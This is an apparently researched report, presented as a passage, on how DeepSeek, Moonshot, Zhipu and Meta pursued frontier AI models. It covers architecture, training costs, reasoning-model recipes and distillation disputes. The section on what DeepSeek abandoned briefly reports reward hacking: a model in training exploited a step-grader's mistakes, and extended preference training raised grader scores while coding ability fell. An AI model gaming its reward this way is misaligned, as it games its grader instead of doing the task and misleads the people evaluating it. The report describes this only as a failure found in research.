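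High-Flyer also learned how to run these machines. When commercial data centres could no longer support the number of chips, it built its own server room. It wrote a training framework, HAI-LLM, which combines several published methods of dividing a model among chips. DeepSeek used this framework for its early experiments. High-Flyer lent DeepSeek some of its staff, who had not trained a frontier language model but had presumably dealt with broken chips and slow networks, which took up much of the Meta engineers' time on OPT-175B.

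### Liang's hiring policy

In a 2023 conversation with Yu, Liang agreed that a company with short-term goals should hire experienced people, but he thought ability, creativity and enthusiasm mattered more over a longer period. In his view, an experienced person says at once how to do a job, while an inexperienced one keeps trying until they find a solution that fits the present situation. High-Flyer had filled its core technical posts mostly with people who had graduated within the previous two years.

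He described the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model in similar terms in a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. They were mostly new graduates, doctoral students near the end of their courses and people a few years out of university. None had come back to China from abroad. Anyone could use the training cluster without asking permission, so a junior researcher could test an odd idea.

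DeepSeek's junior researchers also cost less to employ. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that they earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year, compared with about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What the Hoover study found

An outside study broadly confirms Liang's account, with some complications. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) reconstructed where all 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers had studied and worked, using the institutions listed on their publications in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that added two more papers.

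| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 | 80 |
| Authors on every paper | 31 | 31 |

Of the 49 people with US experience in the first study, 31 had spent only a year there. But the 31 authors who appeared on every paper were more likely than the rest to have spent time outside China. Half of the 28 whose affiliations were available had done so.

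Zegart and Johnston also dispute that the team was inexperienced. The median DeepSeek author had an h-index of 7, meaning seven papers with at least seven citations each, compared with a median of 6 among those credited on OpenAI's o1 system card. Many of the DeepSeek researchers had therefore published research, but that does not mean they had trained a large model.

The figures for foreign experience are probably too high. The authors' American affiliations include a children's hospital, the drug company Pfizer and a maker of fuel cells, which suggests that OpenAlex sometimes mixed up records for DeepSeek's staff with those of other people of the same name. It also lists Liang as moving back and forth between China and the United States, whereas his interviewer in ChinaTalk wrote that he had always kept a local background. Not everyone in the study trained models. Of the 197 people credited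 on the V3 paper, 47 worked on data annotation, business or compliance.

The list of 65 American institutions is the most telling evidence. Google appears on it once, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do not appear. OpenAlex could miss an engineer who never published, but it would be unlikely to miss a group of veterans like the one at Anthropic.

### Small tests before large models

DeepSeek's first large model, described in January 2024, had 67 billion parameters. It was dense, like Meta's Llama models, meaning that it used every parameter for every token. Most Chinese companies were then copying Llama's architecture directly, according to Liang's interviewer. Liang thought this was reasonable for a company that wanted to sell applications quickly. But he estimated that the best Chinese developers needed twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because their model designs and training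 methods were weaker, and that their less efficient use of data doubled that requirement. He wanted to close this fourfold gap, so DeepSeek began to change the architecture.

The first change was to the mixture of experts. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, started from GShard, a Google design that sends each token to two of a small number of large experts. They made two alterations:

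- They cut each expert into several smaller ones and used more of them for each token, so the amount of calculation stayed the same. With 16 experts and two in use, there are 120 possible combinations. If each expert becomes four, and eight are in use, there are over 4 billion, so the model can match its experts to the text much more precisely.
- They kept some experts switched on for every token, to hold knowledge that all text needs. Otherwise, many experts would each have to learn the same basic grammar. Dai and colleagues credited an earlier paper with a prototype of this idea.

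DeepSeek tested the design on a model with only 2 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of text. It matched a GShard model that had 1.5 times the expert parameters and compute, and in ablations, both alterations helped. DeepSeek then trained a 16-billion-parameter version on 2 trillion tokens, which performed about as well as its own dense 7-billion-parameter model with about 40% of the computation. A preliminary 145-billion-parameter version was comparable to DeepSeek's dense 67-billion-parameter model with less than 30% of the computation. Luo Fuli, who co-wrote the paper, later moved to the phone maker Xiaomi.

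V2, released in May 2024, had 236 billion parameters, of which 21 billion were active for each token. It combined the new mixture of experts with DeepSeek's new form of attention, multi-head latent attention (MLA). When a model writes text, it stores a set of numbers for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. In a long conversation, these numbers fill the chip's memory. MLA compresses them into a much shorter list and reconstructs what it needs. According to ChinaTalk's translation, this cut the memory required to 5–13% of the usual amount.

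Liang said the idea came from a young researcher who had reviewed how attention mechanisms were developing and decided to design an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team, which took months to make it work. One AI researcher told the interviewer that most companies would have rejected such a proposal at the start, because hardly anyone had successfully changed the attention mechanism at large scale. This fits Liang's view that inexperience can be useful, though a company that describes only its successes doesn't reveal how many other experiments by young researchers failed.

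### V3 and low-precision training

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. DeepSeek kept both designs from V2, which had in effect tested them at full scale. It also trained V3 to predict more than one token ahead, an idea from other researchers' published work. V3 introduced two important new methods.

One of DeepSeek's methods kept too many tokens from going to the same expert within a model. Developers had usually added a penalty for this to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse, because training then partly rewards it for spreading tokens evenly rather than for predicting text. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable number, which the software adds to the expert's score when it chooses where to send a token. After every training step, the software lowers this number for overloaded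 experts and raises it for underused ones.

Suppose a busy expert has a score of 0.62 for some token and an idle one has 0.60. If each adjustment is 0.001, the gap shrinks by 0.002 per step, and after about ten steps the idle expert starts to receive such tokens. The adjustment affects only which expert is chosen, and the original score still determines how much weight its output gets. DeepSeek reports that models trained this way performed better than models that relied on the penalty alone. DeepSeek still kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalances within a single text.

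The other new method was training mostly with 8-bit numbers, which need half the memory of 16-bit ones and which newer NVIDIA chips process faster. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so software has to multiply the numbers by a scale factor to fit them into the available range. If one value is huge, the scale factor that fits it can push nearly all the others towards zero. DeepSeek used a separate scale factor for each group of 128 values, so that an outlier affected only its own group, and added up the results with more precise numbers.

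Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, report that the company first tried this method on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, and that accuracy was less than 0.25% lower than with 16-bit training. Outside researchers confirm that the method was new. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) notes that earlier published methods used much coarser groups. It adds that DeepSeek's having to write its own code suggests none of them was good enough to save money in practice. So DeepSeek could not have copied this method from a paper, although engineers at other companies may have had similar unpublished methods.

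DeepSeek says that it had no irrecoverable loss spikes while training V3 and never had to return to an earlier checkpoint. Meta's engineers had repeatedly gone back to earlier checkpoints when training a model about a quarter of the size. Three years of published work on instability must have helped DeepSeek, but it had also practised on a series of its own models during the previous year.

### The $5.6 million figure

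V3 became famous for its low cost, which DeepSeek calculated by multiplying the hours its chips were in use by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

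The chip-hours are plausible, so the result can be explained without a hidden cluster. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens requires about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek used 2,048 of NVIDIA's H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. With that many chips, pretraining would have taken about 54 days. Each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion operations per second, roughly a third of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

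But this figure covers one successful run by a team that already knew what to do. DeepSeek says in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and ablations. It also excludes salaries, any earlier runs that failed, and the cost of V2. Cottier estimated that the total compute for GPT-3 and OPT-175B cost three and a half to four times as much as the final run. A similar ratio would put V3's total compute cost at roughly $20 million.

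Zegart and Johnston cite experts who believe that the true compute costs were closer to half a billion dollars. ChinaTalk quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel's guess that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, far more than it had acknowledged. If these estimates are right, they come closer to measuring the cost of having a laboratory that can train a model like V3 than the cost of V3 itself, because a company can use the same chips for several years to train other models and serve customers.

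Part of that price is trial and error. In a year of full use, even High-Flyer's old A100s, each about a third as fast as an H800, could have done about ten times the computation of the V3 run. Epoch AI finds that AI companies generally spend most of their compute on experiments, and that DeepSeek's Chinese rivals MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on these than on final training runs. In 2023, Liang told Yu that a company could replicate existing models cheaply from public papers and code, perhaps in a few tries, but that research needed all kinds of experiments and comparisons. V3's low cost is good evidence that DeepSeek's recipe was efficient, but a newcomer with $5.6 million could not have done the same.

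### V4 and a less stable run

DeepSeek released R1, its first reasoning model, a month after V3, and kept improving V3 through 2025. It released a preview of V4 in April 2026. The larger version of V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, the training took about 10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as V3 but half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained four years earlier.

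The scores below come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and compare the pretrained models before post-training. V4-Flash is the smaller version, with 284 billion parameters.

| Test | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual questions) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 62.8 | 69.5 | 76.8 |
| BigCodeBench (more practical programming) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |
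| LongBench-V2 (long documents) | 40.2 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

V4-Flash beat V3.2 on most tests with about a third of the active parameters, so DeepSeek had clearly improved its recipe as well as its model's size. After post-training, V4-Pro at its highest setting beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests and did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek estimated that it was about three to six months behind the frontier on these tests, which are the kind on which it does best. V4-Pro still trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro on factual knowledge. On tasks that need many steps with tools, it was level with other Chinese open-weight models and somewhat behind the best closed ones.

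DeepSeek borrowed more openly for V4 than for V3. It replaced its main optimiser with Muon. An independent researcher and his collaborators had invented Muon, and Moonshot AI, another Chinese laboratory, had shown how to use it on large models. DeepSeek also adopted hyper-connections, a design from the Chinese company ByteDance. In an ordinary model, each layer adds its result to a single running signal, whereas hyper-connections keep several parallel signals (four in V4) and mix them between layers.

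DeepSeek found that this mixing often became numerically unstable in models with many layers. Each mixing step can enlarge the signal slightly, and the growth compounds over 61 layers. The engineers therefore required every weight in the mixing table to be zero or positive and every row and column to add up to one, which lets mixing redistribute the signal but not amplify it.

V4 was harder to train than V3. The loss kept spiking, and going back to an earlier checkpoint only postponed the next spike. The engineers noticed that the spikes always came with extreme values in the expert layers, and that choosing experts seemed to make these values worse. One remedy, taken from OpenAI's published work, was to cap certain internal values at 10. The other was to choose each token's experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters, which broke the feedback between the choice of experts and the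 extreme values. The second remedy slowed training by about 20%, so the software switched it on only after a spike and later switched it off.

DeepSeek admits that it does not fully understand why either remedy works. Its engineers had already trained several of the world's largest open-weight models, but they still had to find the remedies by experiment. Veterans from OpenAI or Google might have recognised the fault sooner if those companies had encountered it, but experience with one design does not transfer completely to the next.

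### Whether DeepSeek shows that veterans are unnecessary

DeepSeek refutes the strongest claim about people, that only veterans of a leading laboratory can bring an entrant close to the frontier. It also wasn't noticeably slow, taking 19 months to produce V3, while xAI took 23 months to reach the frontier and Anthropic took 38. DeepSeek started later than Anthropic and had much more published research to read, but Mistral, whose founders were veterans, started at about the same time as DeepSeek and fell behind it.

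The experience of returnees is unlikely to change this conclusion. Even if the Hoover figures are right, most of those who had worked or studied in the United States had spent only a year there, usually at a university. A year in a good academic group teaches someone to do research, but no university was training models on this scale.

A stronger objection is that DeepSeek had High-Flyer's engineers. Its researchers were inexperienced, but High-Flyer had been building and running clusters since 2019, and DeepSeek's efficiency came largely from this kind of engineering. Its 8-bit training and its methods for keeping chips busy while they exchange data required detailed knowledge of the hardware. DeepSeek may therefore have had the kind of veterans it needed most, though they came from finance.

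DeepSeek also learned from other Chinese laboratories. The DeepSeekMoE paper lists several authors with positions at Peking, Tsinghua or Nanjing University, and another group at Tsinghua had trained GLM-130B in 2022. There is no record of what these researchers told each other. Most of the visible borrowing was of published methods, and it went in both directions. Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, used the training setup from the V2 paper for his own models, and Mistral later adopted the V3 architecture for Large 3. Liang was not worried about this. He said that DeepSeek was protected by the know-how its staff built up as they worked. The limited success of Large 3 supports his view.

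Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of its Claude models. If DeepSeek did, this could have improved its models' answers, but it would not explain how the company pretrained V3 so cheaply or designed an architecture that others copied.

It is unclear how much DeepSeek's hiring policy contributed to its success. China's seven prominent large-model start-ups in 2024 could all read the same papers and recruit from the same universities, although some preferred to hire from overseas. DeepSeek was the only one with its own reserve of 10,000 A100s, and its owner did not need it to make money. Other start-ups with equally young teams might have done as well with the same chips and freedom to experiment.

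## How followers matched o1 and later models: published recipes and rivals' outputs

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, which put every other developer behind. OpenAI had shown that a new kind of training worked but kept most of the method secret. The months that followed are therefore close to a natural experiment on how far followers can get from a demonstration alone.

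According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), large-scale reinforcement learning had taught o1 to work through a chain of thought, and its results kept improving with more training and more time to think. On the mathematics competition AIME 2024, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems in a single attempt, o1-preview solved 44.6%, and o1 solved 74.4%. OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the rewards, the training problems or the amount of compute. It published a few complete chains of thought as examples but showed customers only summaries, and listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the full versions.

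### The first followers

The table counts months from the release of the o1 preview.

| Developer | First reasoning model | Announced | Months after o1 | What the developer published about its method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | k0-math (mathematics only) | November 2024 | 2 | Detailed paper on a successor, Kimi k1.5, in January 2025 |
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | November 2024 | 2 | Detailed paper on R1 in January 2025 |
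| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | November 2024 | 2.5 | Parameters but no recipe |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 2024 | 3 | Almost nothing |
| xAI | Grok 3 | February 2025 | 5 | Almost nothing |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 5.5 | Almost nothing |
| Mistral AI | Magistral | June 2025 | 9 | Detailed paper |

Four developers had a reasoning model of some kind within about three months of o1, before anyone had published a full recipe. xAI and Anthropic could have borrowed something from the January papers, but they had probably started work long before then. Of the seven, only Mistral clearly waited for a published recipe.

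The early models were not all as good as o1. Alibaba's scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, little better than the o1 preview. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on the same test two months later. However, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) combined several harder benchmarks and found that R1 was still 12 points behind o1. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, so the lag was 8.5 months by this broader measure.

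Release dates are also a poor guide to when a team mastered the method. A researcher at Epoch AI has heard "through word of mouth" that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. He finds this plausible, but it is unconfirmed. If it is true, Anthropic took another five months to release one. OpenAI had presumably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the real gap between the companies could have been longer or shorter than the table shows.

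OpenAI itself had taken far longer. Its former head of research, Bob McGrew, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the company began developing the idea in earnest in 2021, and that the idea then spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in a few months. He also says that even an obvious idea can be slow to turn into a product. For example, while training o1, OpenAI already knew it wanted the model to use tools while reasoning, but it needed about six more months to make this work and release it.

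The followers had a good deal of published research to build on. OpenAI had published work in 2023 on grading the individual steps of a solution, and DeepSeek had published its reinforcement-learning algorithm, GRPO, in early 2024. But they had no reason to commit their computing power to one of many promising ideas until o1 gave them one. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after the first one did. It also cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design scored 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%.

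### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) begins with an experiment called R1-Zero, which started from the pretrained version of V3 and used no worked examples of reasoning. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Its only instructions were to reason before answering and to mark the two parts. A program checked mathematical answers against known solutions and ran code against tests. GRPO then made the better answers in each group more likely.

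After 10,400 steps and more than 5 million answers, the model's score on AIME 2024 had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The first version of the paper, which Mistral used for comparison, gave 71.0%.) The answers became much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" appeared five to seven times as often, because the model increasingly checked and revised its own work. Nobody had shown it how to do this, but its pretraining data included plenty of human reasoning, along with some ChatGPT answers that DeepSeek had collected from the web.

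R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. The engineers therefore started again with a few thousand readable examples, which cut the AIME score to 59.0%. They needed two rounds of reinforcement learning, with more training on the model's own correct answers in between, to raise the score to 79.8% in the final R1. They rewarded answers that people would like only in the last 400 of the second round's 1,700 steps. When they continued for longer, the model's scores from the grader rose while its programming got worse.

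All this took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. That is about 5% of the figure for V3, and both figures exclude earlier experiments. Training R1-Zero took just over eight days on 512 chips. A team with a strong pretrained model can therefore make several attempts at the method in the time a single pretraining run takes. This helps explain why the ability to train reasoning models spread so much faster than the ability to train a model like GPT-4.

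### What DeepSeek tried and abandoned

The paper also describes what did not work:

- **Small models.** Reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. As their answers got longer, the models began to repeat themselves. DeepSeek saw large gains only after it moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more.
- **Grading each step.** DeepSeek trained a second model to score the steps of a solution. It was hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether one was right, and the model in training learned to exploit the grader's mistakes.
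- **Tree search.** DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had explored many possible continuations of a game. Text has vastly more possible continuations than Go, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough model to guide the search.

OpenAI's publications had made grading each step of a model's reasoning look promising, so outsiders had good reason to spend months on it. DeepSeek's list of failed approaches probably saved readers as much work as its training recipe did.

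Not all small models failed. DeepSeek later ran the same kind of training on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba, which then scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's conventionally trained version. Alibaba had released the model before o1 existed, so its training data could not have contained o1's answers. This is some of the better evidence that the method works without a reasoning model to copy.

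### Reproductions from the paper

Other teams soon tested how complete the recipe was. Qiying Yu and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied GRPO to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B. DeepSeek had reported 47% on AIME 2024 with the same model, but their first attempt reached only 30%. In March 2025 they published a set of corrections called DAPO, which raised the score to 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used.

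In one correction, Yu and colleagues raised the limit on how much an update can increase a token's probability from the usual 20% to 28%. Under the usual limit, a token that the model chooses 1% of the time can rise only to 1.2%, so a rare but useful habit, such as stopping to check a result, hardly becomes more common. They also discarded groups in which the answers were all correct or all wrong, as Mistral later did.

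MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up founded in late 2021, had the same trouble with its model M1. It found that the limit was suppressing words like "however" and "wait", and changed the formula so that every token still contributed to the update. A second fault triggered no warning. The training software and the software that generated the model's answers assigned different probabilities to the same text, and the rewards did not rise. MiniMax traced this to rounding in the last layer and switched that layer to 32-bit numbers. In June 2025 it reported that M1 scored 86% on AIME 2024 after three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips, at a rental cost of about $535,000.

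DeepSeek had known about the limit all along. The revised version of its paper, published in Nature in September 2025, calls the setting crucial and gives the value used for R1, which was far looser than usual. The January version omitted this value. The 30% was already a good start, and although ByteDance's team and MiniMax had to find the problem by experiment, they did so within months.

OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from their models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek told the paper's Nature reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, could not be completely sure, but he thought the reproduction attempts showed that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without those examples.

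### What distillation can transfer

Anyone could also use R1's outputs to train other models. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 answers, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning examples, and trained smaller Qwen models to produce similar ones. The set contained about 4.3 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of V3's pretraining text. The table below gives percentage scores for single attempts. MATH-500 consists of competition problems that are easier than AIME's.

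| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
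| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

At 32 billion parameters, training a model on R1's outputs worked much better than repeating DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, and it took far less computing power. But the gain can be narrow. The smallest distilled model easily beat GPT-4o in mathematics but did much worse than GPT-4o in science and programming. A model can learn a way of working through problems from relatively few examples, but it learns most of its facts in pretraining, and its size limits how many it can store. A distilled model's benchmark scores can therefore make it look more capable than it is.

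Epoch AI tried to estimate from results like these how much compute distillation saves. Distilling R1 reduced the pretraining compute needed by several times when judged on GPQA, and by a hundred times or more when judged on MATH problems. A gap this large suggests that neither test is a good guide to general ability. From broader evidence, including OLMo 3, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce compute several-fold while preserving most of a model's abilities. It doubts that the reduction reaches tenfold, which is roughly the compute gap between the poorer developers and the leaders. Its evidence is thin, and some of it concerns companies distilling their own models, with better access to the teacher model than a rival would have.

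Distillation was also much less useful for copying o1 than for copying R1, because DeepSeek published R1's parameters and complete reasoning, while OpenAI gave customers only o1's answers and a summary of its reasoning. Hiding the full reasoning did not give OpenAI much extra time, since other developers followed within three months. They may have trained on some of o1's answers, but they could not simply copy the reasoning behind them.

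### Anthropic's accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting Claude's answers. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms and its ban on commercial use in China. The third column below assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI takes from the researcher Nathan Lambert.

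| Developer | Alleged exchanges | Rough number of tokens | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 34 billion | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 billion | Coding, tool use |

Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from technical records, which outsiders cannot inspect. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, described the accusation as part of a long argument about where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. The Chinese government has called such claims groundless.

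DeepSeek's alleged total is about a third of the set it used to distil R1 into small models, so it could hardly account for the abilities of a model like V4. MiniMax's is some thirty times that set. According to Epoch AI, Lambert, who has worked on post-training for Ai2's open models, thinks this much data could meaningfully improve post-training. He adds that to reason well across many kinds of task, a model normally also needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own.

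In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert argues that "synthetic data" describes current practice better than "distillation". Anthropic's account partly supports him. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and that distillers also generate tens of thousands of new tasks to train on. A developer can use such material only if it already knows how to run reinforcement learning. In these cases, a rival's outputs replace paid human experts more than training know-how.

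### Moonshot and Zhipu in 2026

The argument intensified when Moonshot, one of the accused companies, came close to matching the leading developers. Yang Zhilin, who had written well-known language-model papers with Google researchers as a doctoral student, founded the company in March 2023. In July 2025 it released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model that largely reused DeepSeek V3's architecture.

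To train K2, Moonshot had to solve a problem of its own that a rival chatbot's outputs could not have solved. In a medium-sized test, the optimiser Muon let some attention scores grow past 1,000, which threatened to destabilise the run. Moonshot then shrank the responsible parameters whenever a score exceeded 100. It reported no loss spikes in 15.5 trillion tokens of pretraining.

Kimi K3 followed on 16 July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters. FutureSearch puts it third on Artificial Analysis's index at its debut. With K3, its developer met FutureSearch's looser standard for reaching the frontier, which requires only a top-five model, after 40 months. xAI met the same standard after 28 months. K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work. They also pointed out that developers can raise a public benchmark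 score by training on very similar tasks.

Within a week the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, cited information held by the US government. He also said Moonshot had obtained advanced NVIDIA chips despite American export controls, which would make compute part of the explanation. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers.

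Other researchers objected that nobody had published evidence of distillation, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). A model can also learn to call itself Claude from web pages, just as Grok once cited OpenAI's policy. In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

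Moonshot probably trained on Claude's outputs to some extent, since two leading developers and the US government all say it distilled American models. But Anthropic released Fable 5 only about five weeks before K3 came out. Five weeks is enough time to improve a model's post-training, but far too little to pretrain one with 2.8 trillion parameters.

Zhipu, the company behind GLM-130B, took longer. It was founded in 2019, before GPT-3. Its GLM-5, from February 2026, has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and Zhipu trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, this took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice as much as DeepSeek V3. Cloutier and colleagues found that a later version, GLM-5.2, overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.2 six months after that model's release, but OpenAI had better models by then.

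Zhipu was thus about half a year behind, seven years after its founding. Anthropic did not name it among the distillers. Zhipu's Tang Jie said in early 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. Zhipu was one of the earliest entrants and had years of experience with large training runs, but that experience alone did not bring it to the frontier.

### What is left for know-how

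If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of three, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would still have to use it about three times as efficiently to catch up. Most of these companies are still behind. MiniMax and Zhipu together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic in 2025. Their heavy spending on experiments would also make little sense if they could get most of what they needed from Claude.

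*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that outputs from leading models give a new reasoning model an efficient start but are far from the main reason for Chinese progress. Anthropic, by contrast, says that this progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Both could be right about different parts of the work. Distillation probably matters most in coding and tool use, the subjects of most of the alleged traffic, and little in pretraining.

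A cut in access would help to show how much distillation contributed. If the leaders limited their best models to selected customers and the followers' lag then grew quickly, distillation must have accounted for much of the followers' progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that the setback would be only temporary and would hit independent companies hardest, because large ones such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of data from their own products.

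But followers would still have some models to distill from. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* notes that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to use instead of Claude or GPT. American companies use them too. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the start-up Thinking Machines pretrained its model Inkling independently, then began its post-training with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

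## Meta, Xiaomi and Tencent: catching up by hiring

Any developer could read DeepSeek's papers, but an experienced researcher can work for only one company at a time. From June 2025, Meta, Xiaomi and Tencent all recruited prominent people from OpenAI, DeepSeek or other leading laboratories. Each company already had money, engineers and its own language models, so its models from before and after the hires can be compared. If people bring training know-how with them, these companies' models should have improved quickly after the hires.

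### Llama 4 and Behemoth

Meta seemed well placed in early 2025. It had trained OPT-175B and three generations of Llama, and its largest Llama 3 models had led the open-weight field at release. It used more than 100,000 chips for Llama 4. In April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth. Wolfe's *Llama 4* gives Behemoth's size as 2 trillion parameters, with 288 billion active for each token.

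An experimental version of Maverick, tuned for conversation, went straight to second place on LMArena. Meta released a different version, and the released models were a disappointment.

Meta never released Behemoth. *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had postponed the model until the autumn or later, after engineers struggled to improve it much. *Meta Plans to Abandon Llama 4 Behemoth* (climateerinvest, 2025) summarises a New York Times report that Meta finished training the model but held it back because it had performed poorly in internal tests.

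*Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) gives the most detailed explanation, blaming Meta's use of chunked attention, among other things. Ordinary attention relates every token to all earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Chunked attention cuts the text into blocks and relates each token only to earlier ones in the same block. With four equal blocks, this takes about a quarter of the comparisons. But it cuts off the first token in a block from everything before it, and a reasoning model's chain of thought often runs over several blocks. Some of Behemoth's layers still covered the whole text, but Patel and colleagues think this was not enough. They also believe Meta lacked the long-text tests that would have revealed the problem.

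Partway through the run, Meta also changed how Behemoth assigned tokens to its experts. It started with expert choice, a method Google introduced in 2022, in which each expert picks the tokens that suit it best. If a batch has 128,000 tokens, the model has 128 experts, and each token gets one expert on average, then every expert takes exactly 1,000 tokens and none is idle. But expert choice works poorly when the model writes, because the model produces one token at a time and the experts have almost nothing to choose from. Developers who start with expert choice therefore usually finish training with the standard method, in which each token picks its experts. Meta did this too, but Patel and colleagues say the switch left Behemoth clearly worse than a model that had used the standard method throughout.

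Meta also changed the training text during the run, moving from public web collections to pages from its own crawler. It struggled to clean these pages and remove duplicates because it had never tested those processes at such a scale. It also made some design choices without proper ablations. The team had competing research directions and nobody with the authority to choose between them.

Meta's engineers had run small tests of their data before training OPT-175B, and ablations were standard practice everywhere, so the failure with Behemoth looks more like one of management than of missing knowledge. Experienced teams also make serious mistakes. While preparing GPT-4.5, OpenAI thought the model was generalising unusually well to code it had never seen, until it discovered mid-run that some of that code also appeared in the public training data. Patel and colleagues present their account of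 Behemoth as their own belief and name no sources inside Meta, so the details are less certain than the delay.

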